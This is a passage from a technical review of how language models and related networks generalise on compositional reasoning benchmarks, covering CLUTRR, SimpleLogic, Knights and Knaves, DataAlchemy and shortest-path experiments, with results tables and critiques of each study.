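Here *x*<sub>il</sub> represents the pair of person *i* and person *l*, and *x*<sub>lj</sub> the pair of *l* and *j*. The learned matrices *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> transform the two, and ⊙ multiplies the results element by element. The weight α<sub>ilj</sub> sets how much the third person, *l*, counts. After one more learned transformation, the result *a*<sub>ij</sub> updates the representation of the pair of *i* and *j*.

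For the Allison story, two rounds are enough.

- Round 1: Allison and Nancy meet through Pedro, and brother followed by mother gives mother. Pedro and Elvira meet through Nancy, and mother followed by mother gives grandmother.
- Round 2: Allison and Elvira meet through Pedro (brother, then grandmother) and through Nancy (mother, then mother). Both routes give grandmother.

Each round can join stretches worked out in the previous round, so the reach can double from two hops to four to eight. Ten hops need only four rounds, and the network that Bergen and colleagues used on CLUTRR runs eight rounds, all with the same weights. It beat two transformers adapted to graphs by wide margins, both when trained on 2 to 3 hops and when trained on 2 to 4. With training on 2 to 4 hops, it also beat the original graph attention network.

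### A layer that composes exactly

Like the Edge Transformer, Mohsenvand's 2026 layer has a state for each pair of people and updates it through a third person. The main difference is that, when it works from a family graph, Mohsenvand's layer stores yes-or-no marks rather than the approximate numbers the Edge Transformer stores.

For each ordered pair of people, the layer can mark any of twenty relations. During training, it learns a table of rules for combining two relations, using only the answers to two-relation stories, and the table then stays fixed. On each pass of a loop at test time, the layer checks every pair against every third person. Where the table has a rule for the two relations that link the pair through that person, the layer marks the resulting relation.

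The layer stays accurate on longer chains because its marks are exact. Each mark is either on or off, so a relation derived in the fourth loop is as definite as one stated in the story. If the layer carried approximate numbers instead, small errors could build up from loop to loop. On a simpler task, working out who is older from a list of comparisons, a version that used approximate numbers fell to 71% at 256 facts, while the exact version made no mistakes.

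Trying every third person also matters because most pairs of relations do not combine into anything. Twenty relations make 400 ordered pairs, and CLUTRR has only 62 rules. This count is higher than the sixteen rules in the published list because it treats mother and father as separate relations. A solver that only worked from left to right could get stuck on a chain that another grouping would solve.

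With family graphs as input, Mohsenvand's layer learned exactly the 62 rules in all six runs. It got 1,139 of 1,146 test stories right after training on 2 to 3 hops, and 1,039 of 1,048 after training on 2 to 4. The nine it missed after the longer training chains are the short stories with two valid answers mentioned earlier. It made no mistakes on stories with five to ten relations. The best earlier system in the comparison Mohsenvand cites scored 98% on stories with ten.

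This was not a blind test, because Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions of the training procedure on the same test stories. One of them, trained on 2 to 3 hops, learned all 62 true rules but also 65 to 73 false ones, and scored about 80%. The validation stories were only as long as the training stories and didn't reveal the problem. A false rule that does no harm in a three-hop story can lead to a wrong answer in a ten-hop one, so in-distribution accuracy can't show that a model has learned the right rules.

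### Reading and composing

The same layer can take its facts from a graph or from a language model's reading of the story, so the gap between the two scores measures how much performance is lost in reading. Mohsenvand used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. For each pair of people named near each other, the model gave a probability for each relation word and for "unknown". These are the results after training on 2 to 3 hops.

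| What composes the relations | Where the facts come from | All test stories | Ten relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer | The family graph | 99.4% | 100% |
| The layer | A reading tuned on the stories' answers | 66.6% | 55% |
| The layer | The language model, with probabilities | 60.6% | 48% |
| The layer | The language model, as yes-or-no marks | 36.9% | 14% |
| The language model | Its own reading, reasoning step by step | 38.0% | 27% |

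The other split, which trains on 2 to 4 hops, shows the same pattern. The language model alone scored 33.3%, and the layer with the tuned reading scored 64.6%.

The language model identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read all ten facts of a long story correctly only about 30% of the time (0.886<sup>10</sup>). It also named a relation for 31% of the pairs for which the story states no relation. The exactness of yes-or-no marks works well on graphs, but here it lets each mistake combine with other facts and spread, and no amount of correct evidence can outweigh the mistake.

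The layer fixes much of this by multiplying the probabilities of the facts in each derivation and returning the answer from the most probable derivation. For example, a derivation from facts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, so it ranks above one that relies on a fact with probability 0.3.

Tuning the reading on the stories' answers added another 6 points on this split, but the share of stated relations it named correctly fell from 88.6% to between 76.5% and 79.1%. The tuned version had started to output relation words that no story states, using them as codes that the rule table happened to turn into right answers. The higher score is a poor measure of how well the system understands the text, and these codes would be useless with any other table.

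Cleaner sentences remove most of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, Mohsenvand used statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. The language model read the direction correctly in 24,190 of 24,192 sentences. Combined with the layer, which had trained on at most 16 statements, it answered every test question correctly in contexts of 1,000 statements. On its own, the language model got 44% right, slightly worse than guessing. It could read single sentences but could not chain many of them together, so these are different skills.

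Larger language models can also compose relations. To test this, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had each model extract the facts, then used a logic program with hand-written rules to compose them. The table compares the resulting scores with each model's best score without such rules.

| Model | Best without hand-written rules | Model reads, logic program composes |
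|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 72.3% |

Perfect composition would raise Llama-3-70B's score on CLUTRR by almost 10 points but would not improve GPT-5's. A better grasp of the kinship rules would therefore not fix GPT-5's errors on the benchmark.

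GPT-5's 73.2% is the best score in these comparisons for a frontier model asked directly, but it dates from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. On a different sample of 3,073 stories, *Reason Popper-ly* used learned rules to repair faulty steps in a model's reasoning. Its best accuracy fell from 92.6% on the shortest chains to 75.1%, reached with GPT-5.4, on chains of eight to ten. Some of that drop may come from misreading, since longer stories contain more text. Current models can follow long procedures when the input is clean. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6 Astra gave exactly correct answers to 127 of 128 questions on textbook algorithms, with inputs of up to 64 items.

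### Wrong labels and ambiguous stories

Some of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. With a logic program, models of very different strength score between 65% and 73%, as one would expect if many stories had a wrong label or did not determine a unique answer.

The labels match the family graphs, since Mohsenvand's layer could not have scored 99% otherwise. Any large fault must therefore be in stories that don't accurately describe their graphs. Sinha and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only the 79% of texts that all reviewers accepted.

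The known flaws affect about 5% of stories, counting the 4% that are wrong items and the nine stories (0.9%) that have two valid answers. If both rates hold for the whole test set and GPT-5 missed every flawed story, the flaws would account for about 5 of its 27 points of error. The true share could be larger for long stories, which join several crowd-written texts and so have more places for a fault. Zhang and colleagues also found multiple wrong or incomplete labels in their case studies. Their scoring reduces the harm from incomplete labels, because a system can name several relations and is marked correct if any of them is right.

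However, trained annotators scored perfectly on stories of up to six relations, which would be hard to do if a quarter of the labels were wrong. That leaves roughly 20 points of GPT-5's error unexplained. Auditing the stories that every strong model gets wrong would show whether they are badly written or just difficult.

### Would the 62 rules be any use elsewhere?

The knowledge in the table does carry over to other problems that use the same kinship terms. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* gave GPT-3.5 kinship rules written by GPT-4, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the symbolic form of CLUTRR roughly doubled, rising by 27.2 points. The rules did not significantly improve its accuracy on the prose form, because many of its mistakes there had other causes. A program for searching family records could presumably use the same table.

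The table does not help outside that vocabulary, even with other kinship problems. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 73 problems about Chinese kinship, which has more than 500 titles, some of which depend on who is older. CLUTRR's table has no entries for such titles. Zhang and colleagues did not try their logic program on these problems because writing the rules would have been too hard. GPT-4o, which has no explicit table, got up to 71.2% of them right. The table cannot be used on GraphQA either, since its edges have no labels to look up.

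The case for a more general skill is that the procedure (find a third person, join two relations, repeat) works for any relations that combine in pairs, including places inside other places and events before other events. But researchers built this procedure into the architecture of the Conditional Theorem Prover, the Edge Transformer and Mohsenvand's layer, and training supplied only the rules. Retraining these models on other rules would therefore test only the architecture.

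The question is more open for a language model, because no one built the procedure into it. If the model handles ten hops after training on three, it must have learned some way of repeating a step, which could in principle work on other relations. CLUTRR can't be used to test whether it works on other relations, because the benchmark's rules never change.

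## When high accuracy rests on statistical regularities

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by keeping the rules fixed and changing only how they sample or present the examples. A model that has learned the rules should score about the same as before, while one that relies on a shortcut may not.

### SimpleLogic: one task, two samplers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran this test with SimpleLogic, a set of small deduction problems. Each problem gives facts about a person called Alice, some rules, and a statement that may or may not follow from them. A small one could look like this:

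- Facts: Alice is happy. Alice is tired.
- Rules: happy and tired gives quiet; quiet gives kind; brave gives rich.

"Alice is kind" follows in two steps, through "quiet". "Alice is rich" does not follow, because nothing establishes that she is brave. Forward chaining, which keeps adding every conclusion the rules allow, always gets the right answer. The real problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and take up to six steps.

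Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT, a small language model by today's standards, can do the task. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on such problems, the cause is not its architecture.

Two samplers generated the training problems. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. Label-Priority first labels each adjective true or false at random, then picks facts and rules that agree with those labels. Both can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of reasoning steps.

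| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The number of steps cannot explain the model's 57.3% accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems, because the same model solved 95.5% of six-step problems from the sampler that generated its training data. The Label-Priority problems are also not too hard for BERT, which reached 99.0% on the six-step ones after training on them. If an untrained model would score 50%, Performance Gap Recovered is 0.99 at two steps and 0.15 at six.

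Training on both samplers did not solve the problem. BERT scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the same mixture, but its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues adjusted Label-Priority to create more alternative proofs.

### Counting rules instead of using them

An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more "yes" answers. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A program that always answered "yes" to the 80-rule problems would therefore be right 92.7% of the time without reading the rules. The share of "yes" answers also tends to rise with the number of rules in the Label-Priority data, but it follows a different curve, so a program that guesses from rule counts learned on one sampler's data will guess poorly on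 the other's.

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which that number did not predict the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. On six-step problems, BERT trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original set and 88.3% on the balanced one. Part of this drop occurred because the balanced problems are harder, since even BERT trained on them scored 2.6 points lower there than on the original set. The remaining 4.6 points are better evidence that BERT had relied on the number of rules.

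Training on balanced data raised six-step accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. This closed about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% reached by direct training, so the number of rules was part of the problem but not most of it.

### Can anyone remove all such features?

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can remove every statistical regularity from a reasoning dataset. The correlation between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic, so any ordinary sampler will produce it. Many other features also predict the answer, such as the number of facts or the average number of conditions in a rule, and a model can combine them.

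Removing several statistical regularities at once requires a much larger pool of problems to choose from. If a share *p* of a group of problems has the answer "yes", the pool must be about 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as large as the balanced set drawn from it. Among problems with 15 facts, *p* is 90.8% and the multiplier is about 5. Restricting the group to a narrow range of rule lengths raises *p* to 97.5% and the multiplier to 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raises *p* to 99.1% and the multiplier to about 56.

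That calculation assumes that researchers balance the data by discarding problems, but they can also edit them. In the example above, replacing "happy and tired gives quiet" with "brave and tired gives quiet" makes "Alice is kind" unprovable without changing the number or length of the rules. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, automated such edits to create pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. The answer's correlation with the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with how often the queried adjective appears fell from 0.431 to 0.078.

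Their work also supports the claim that such features are hard to list. They noticed that the usual way of balancing SimpleLogic by depth left another clue to the answer, because forward chaining on unprovable problems tends to run out of new conclusions early.

The edited pairs improved transfer only modestly. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority problems and tested them on Label-Priority problems of similar size and depth. The edited pairs raised accuracy on direct answers by an average of 7.1 points when the models had also learned to write out proofs, but had no measurable effect when they had not. Learning to write proofs alongside the answers added 18.9 points, so teaching the steps helped more than cleaning the data. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) had also taught the steps, by adding proof steps to SimpleLogic.

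Statistical features are numerous, as argued in 2022, but the known ones are easier to weaken than that argument implies. It is still unknown whether any dataset can be free of such features. Vompa and Tammet warn that a model may exploit more complex patterns that remain after their edits.

### Memorised puzzles that still teach something

A model can also do well by remembering particular problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

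Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her true statement would make Ben a knave, which is a contradiction. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. Suppose Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight." If he were a knave, Ann would be a knight and his statement would be true, which is impossible. So Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave.

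One changed statement has reversed the answer, so a model that remembers the old answer gets the new puzzle wrong. Xie and colleagues built their memorisation score on such changes:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 36 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.4 and its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A low score is good news only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing scores 0.

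Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size from two people to eight, had memorisation scores of around 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. Unreliable reasoning alone could not easily produce scores that high. A model that had memorised nothing and solved each puzzle, original or changed, with probability *p* would score *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25.

Changes of wording reduced accuracy less than changes of logic, except that accuracy was close to zero when Xie and colleagues swapped the roles so that knights lie. This may be due less to memorised puzzles than to the portrayal of knights as good in most other text.

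Yet the same training improved the models on puzzles they could not have memorised. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on smaller and larger ones. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama-3-8B, trained the same way, reached 87% on three-person puzzles.

Memorisation and consistency also rose together during training, which is possible because the memorisation score depends on accuracy as well as consistency. If accuracy rises from 40% to 100% while consistency rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.60, even though the model copes better with changed puzzles.

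Llama-3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, which is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues had flipped the roles of a random number of people in each puzzle, and they suggest that the model learned from the roles that remained correct. But if every number from one to all was equally likely, an average of three roles were wrong in a five-person puzzle, which is more than half. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every training answer was wrong, but it did when at most half were.

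### Chains of thought on strings of letters

SimpleLogic and Knights and Knaves show how a model's answers can fail. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the written steps before an answer, known as a chain of thought, are more reliable. They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and trained transformers in it from scratch, so the models could not draw on pretraining.

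The tasks apply operations to short strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and shift moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting that gives CCYN. The model writes NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the task, the length or the format.

The models got 100% of complete solutions right on combinations of operations seen in training, 0.01% on new combinations of familiar operations, and none when some or all of the operations were new. In one example, a model trained only on rotation followed by shift had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, then shifted instead of rotating again.

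Some right answers came from wrong steps. Models trained to rotate and then shift always answered correctly when asked to shift and then rotate, because both orders give the same result. Their intermediate steps were always wrong because they still rotated first. With reversal, where order matters, the models no longer answered correctly.

Models trained on four-letter strings solved no problems with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters, bringing the strings back to four. Training on a mix of text lengths helped.

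Accuracy fell steadily as Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. However, some of these edits changed more than the prompt's format. For example, deleting one of two operation markers turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

Zhao and colleagues explain these failures by the distance between the training and test distributions. They prove that

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term,

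where *B* is the largest possible error on one example and Δ is the distance, from 0 to 1. This inequality allows failure but does not predict it. If no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error possible. A model that solved every new combination would satisfy it equally well.

A simpler explanation is that the training data had too little variety. Two operations make only four two-step sequences, and in one experiment the models trained on three and were tested on the fourth. Memorising three sequences is easier than learning two operations, and it works just as well on the training data.

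### The objection from small models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters can't support conclusions about systems thousands of times larger. He adds that rotating letters is computation, with no wrong turns to notice and correct. He also objects that the study doesn't compare its models with people, who do worse outside their field too.

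Zhao and colleagues address the point about size in their revised study, published in July 2026. Models trained from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, all showed the same pattern. So did two pretrained models after supervised fine-tuning to reproduce given solutions to two-step problems.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 100% |
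| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |

These results rule out small model size as the whole explanation. They are less informative about how large models normally reason, because the fine-tuning was narrow. It consisted of 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. A 14-billion-parameter model that can apply two operations in a row but not a single one has probably learned a rigid template. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at random, as expected, since they had not been told what the markers meant. Explaining the operations in words, without fine-tuning, would give a more informative comparison.

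Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results on new combinations. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports a similar failure with the number of steps held constant. A model pretrained separately on two operations scored 0% on their combination, and reinforcement learning helped only when pretraining had included a modest share of combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B often exceeded 69% on single mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together.

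Several results point the other way:

- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning it solved 60% to 70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. It stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained pretrained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one.
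- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Their models coped with more numbers and with new solution structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

The closest comparison with DataAlchemy is *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which also uses string operations but has 24 of them, nested to different depths. In that paper, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy across depths. This fits the explanation from variety, but the training method also changed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of training. The evidence does contradict a general rule that language models cannot go beyond the combinations they trained on.

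### What a drop under resampling can establish

The answer to a SimpleLogic problem depends only on its facts and rules, so a model that carried out forward chaining correctly would score 100% with any sampler. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, call this standard exact learning. It requires a model to be right on every valid input, which is the same as doing well on the least favourable distribution. By this standard, one large drop in accuracy shows that BERT had not learned the full procedure. Good scores on any number of samplers cannot show that a model has learned it. BERT, for example, still failed after training on both samplers.

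A model can learn a good deal of reasoning without becoming exact. BERT's skill at two-step problems transferred almost completely from Rule-Priority to Label-Priority, and the models that failed on altered puzzles still improved on puzzles of other sizes. People also make mistakes, as the crowd workers did on CLUTRR stories with four or more facts.

A drop in accuracy does not show its cause either. Tracing part of BERT's failure to the number of rules required a balanced dataset, and most of the gap remained unexplained. In DataAlchemy, the cause could be the kind of reasoning the models learned or the small number of combinations in their training data. Distinguishing between these would require an experiment that varies the range of training examples while keeping the test fixed.

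## New maps and longer routes: a controlled test with shortest paths

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of finding the shortest route between two points on a grid to test transfer to new maps separately from transfer to longer routes.

### The maps and the two tests

The training map is a 50-by-40 grid of 2,000 junctions, each with its own name, and some links between neighbours are missing. Tong and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch in two stages.

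1. The model reads ten million random walks, on the training map and on the maps that will later serve as tests. It learns which junctions are neighbours. After this stage it always reaches its destination but never by a shortest route.
2. The model learns from examples of shortest routes, all on the training map and none longer than 20 steps.

Each question consists of two junction names. The answer is a route in compass letters, such as E, E, S, E, and it counts as correct only if no shorter route exists. Tong and colleagues call this a direct-answer setting because the model writes no reasoning before the route. The prompt contains no map, so the model has to rely on what it learned in the first stage.

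The first test uses maps that were not in the model's shortest-path training, but the model has already learned their streets. An earlier version of the study, *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, compares this test to giving a map of Paris to someone who has learned to walk the shortest paths in New York. A closer comparison would be someone who has also wandered around Paris for years without trying to be quick.

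These maps differ from the training map in size and in how many links are missing, but the model still found a shortest route more than 90% of the time for lengths within the training range. The untrained baseline is 0% and direct training could reach at most 100%, so Performance Gap Recovered is at least 0.9. Tong and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the remaining distance from the model's internal state, with distances grouped into ten two-step bands. On a new map, it predicted the correct band up to 86% of the time. This is consistent with the model using a rule such as "move to a neighbour that is closer to the destination", which would work on any map, although a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

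Success fell on longer routes, to 77.4% for those of 21 to 30 steps and 53.0% for those of 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map as on new ones, so unfamiliar maps did not cause it.

### Recursive instability

Some decline is unavoidable, because independent errors compound over a long route as they do over a long CLUTRR story. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. If *p* is 0.99, that probability is 0.82 for 20 steps and 0.67 for 40. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small gains in per-step accuracy can also greatly increase the length a model can complete. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length it can complete half the time, from about 69 steps to about 138.

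Tong and colleagues tested whether compounding explains the drop by splitting each long route into two parts of at most 20 steps and giving the model each part as a separate question.

| Success rate | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route, when both parts were right | 81.1% | 58.9% |

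If the model made errors independently and at a constant rate per step, it would complete a whole route about as often as it gets both parts right. For the longest routes, that would be about 80% of the time, but the actual rate is 53%. For a 36-step route split in the middle, these scores imply an error rate of about 0.6% per step when the model does the halves separately and 1.8% when it does the whole route at once.

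Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model can apply its rule on each stretch of the route but can't keep applying it reliably over the whole. This instability accounts for most of the drop between the two columns. If the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have solved about 71% of the longest routes.

The term describes the failure without explaining it. One possible cause is that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Another possibility is that the model has never had to find a shortest route to a destination more than 20 steps away,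 so it may go wrong at the start. Tong and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model the correct first half of a route and asking it to finish.

### Better data, reinforcement learning and more attempts

The choice of training examples made a large difference on new maps. With a small budget of examples, a model that saw one route for each question reached 94% success, while one that saw 32 routes for each of a smaller set of questions reached 82%. Coverage, the share of the training map's junctions that appear in the questions, mattered most. Pairing each starting point with more destinations raised success only from 8% to 29% at 4% coverage, but from 47% to 91% at 32% coverage, with little left to gain beyond that.

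With the architecture and the test held constant, accuracy ranged from 8% to 91% depending only on the training examples. A failure to transfer can therefore come from narrow training data, which bears on the question DataAlchemy left open. A smaller experiment on mathematics suggests the same. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 physics problems, and its score rose from 68% to 77% when the problems covered as many combinations of operations as possible. It reached 74% with more problems per combination and 70% with ten solutions to each problem. On probability problems, however, the first two approaches tied.

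Good coverage did not help with long routes. Adding routes of 32 and 34 steps, as about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes lowered success. But a 30-step route is within the training range once training includes 32-step routes, so the improvement is not evidence of transfer to longer routes. The longer examples may not have to come from the same task. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), training on longer problems from a related task helped transformers solve longer problems in the target task, including mazes.

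Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best supervised model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples improved at first and then overfitted, while reinforcement learning held steady for 20 passes through the data. The two kinds of model failed in nearly the same ways. At route lengths of 41 to 50 steps, about half of the failed routes never reached the destination, and most of the others got there by a detour.

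These runs rewarded the model on the same short routes it had already learned from, which may be why they added so little. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, improved its results even on problems of 15 to 20. The model became more likely to produce at least one correct solution in 128 attempts, so the improvement went beyond solving the same problems more consistently. The equivalent for Tong and colleagues would be to reward routes of 21 to 30 steps.

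Extra computation at test time helped at every length, but performance still declined as routes got longer. Tong and colleagues had the model write ten routes and kept the shortest. Even with ten attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning only matched the supervised model's single attempt. The model answered directly each time, so the result provides little evidence about models that reason before answering. *Can language model plan in extrapolated environments?* (2024) proposes that a model write out a map of its surroundings before planning a path through them.

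### Why rewards for final answers need simple cases

The map experiments show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already handles short routes well. By contrast, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts with almost no skill, and proves when rewards for correct final answers can teach it to work step by step.

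The task uses two separate chains of *n* nodes each. The prompt lists all the links in any order and gives a starting node, and the model has to name the last node in the same chain. The model writes one node after another until it writes one of the two end nodes. It gets a reward of 1 if that end node is correct, and no reward for the nodes in between.

Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such problem in a single step. Writing intermediate nodes makes the task solvable, but the reward does not require the model to take a direct route. A model that mostly steps backwards and occasionally forwards will still eventually reach the correct endpoint.

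The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that starts with a slight preference for stepping forwards over backwards. It has two halves.

- Suppose a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Then, after a training time of order *n*<sup>2</sup>/(*c*ε<sup>2</sup>), every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, however far away it starts.
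- Suppose that every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. Then the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with *n*.

The first half also requires that the training data contain no problems of medium difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their method of proof requires this, since their models learned when the data included such problems.

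The proof models the output as a random walk. Because the untrained model treats all nodes alike, the walk depends only on the probabilities of stepping forwards, stepping backwards and switching chains. Once the model jumps to a distant node or to the other chain, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward no longer depends on where it started.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the model steps forwards with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps. From *d* steps away, it succeeds with probability

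0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>*d*</sup>.

Two steps from the end, this is 82.0%, and raising the 0.8 to 0.81 increases it to 82.8%. Fifty steps from the end, the same improvement raises it only from 50.0007% to 50.0013%. Training makes changes that increase the reward, but the compounding that makes long routes fail also leaves almost no increase to detect at this distance. Near the end of the chain, the reward does favour forward steps, and because the same weights control every step, what the model learns there works at any distance.

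Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the simplifying assumptions and trained a one-layer model on problems of up to four steps. The model solved every test problem of up to eleven steps, always by following the chain.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model, on shuffled equations in which each variable is 0 or 1 and depends on others. The test problems had chains of dependencies 14 links long.

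| Depth of training problems | Accuracy at 14 links |
|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so training only on the hardest problems taught the model almost nothing, while training without any of them worked well. Variety alone does not explain this, because a mixture of three hard levels also scored 52.9%, while a mixture of an easy, a medium and a hard level scored 96.8%. Training on very easy problems alone failed too, so the theorem's guarantee of transfer to any distance does not fully hold for these richer problems.

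Which problems count as simple also depends on the model. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran another experiment with the small arithmetic model from Zhang, Neubig and Yue, which had seen problems with at most ten operations in pretraining. Training it on a mixture of problems with 10 to 20 operations gave 84.8% on the hardest level, compared with 43.2% for training on that level alone.

A second theory adds the condition that difficulty must rise smoothly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that each level then becomes learnable as the model masters the one below, while large gaps cause long periods without progress. This seems to conflict with the first half of the theorem, which allows a wide gap. The results may differ because longer problems in the paper's setting give the model more operations to choose from at each step,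 whereas in the chain task the prompt is the same size wherever the walk starts.

### Why short examples were enough in one study and not in the other

Tong and colleagues found that training on short routes did not prepare a model for long ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training on short chains did prepare a model for long chains, though the two settings differ in several ways.

| | Shortest routes | Two chains |
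|---|---|---|
| Where the graph is | In the model's weights | In the prompt |
| What the model writes | Compass directions | The nodes it visits |
| Choice at each step | Often several ways on | One way forward |
| What earns the reward | A shortest route | The right final node |
| Skill before reinforcement learning | Partly or fully trained on short routes | A slight preference for the right direction |

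The form of the answer may matter most. After writing a junction's name, such as "node 7", a model only has to find the link that leaves that junction, so later steps are no harder than earlier ones. But after writing directions such as E, E, S, E, it has to work out where those moves have led, which gets harder with every letter. Tong and colleagues chose letters so that the model couldn't memorise strings of junction names, but this choice may have caused some of the instability they measured. Repeating the experiment with junction names in the answers would show how much.

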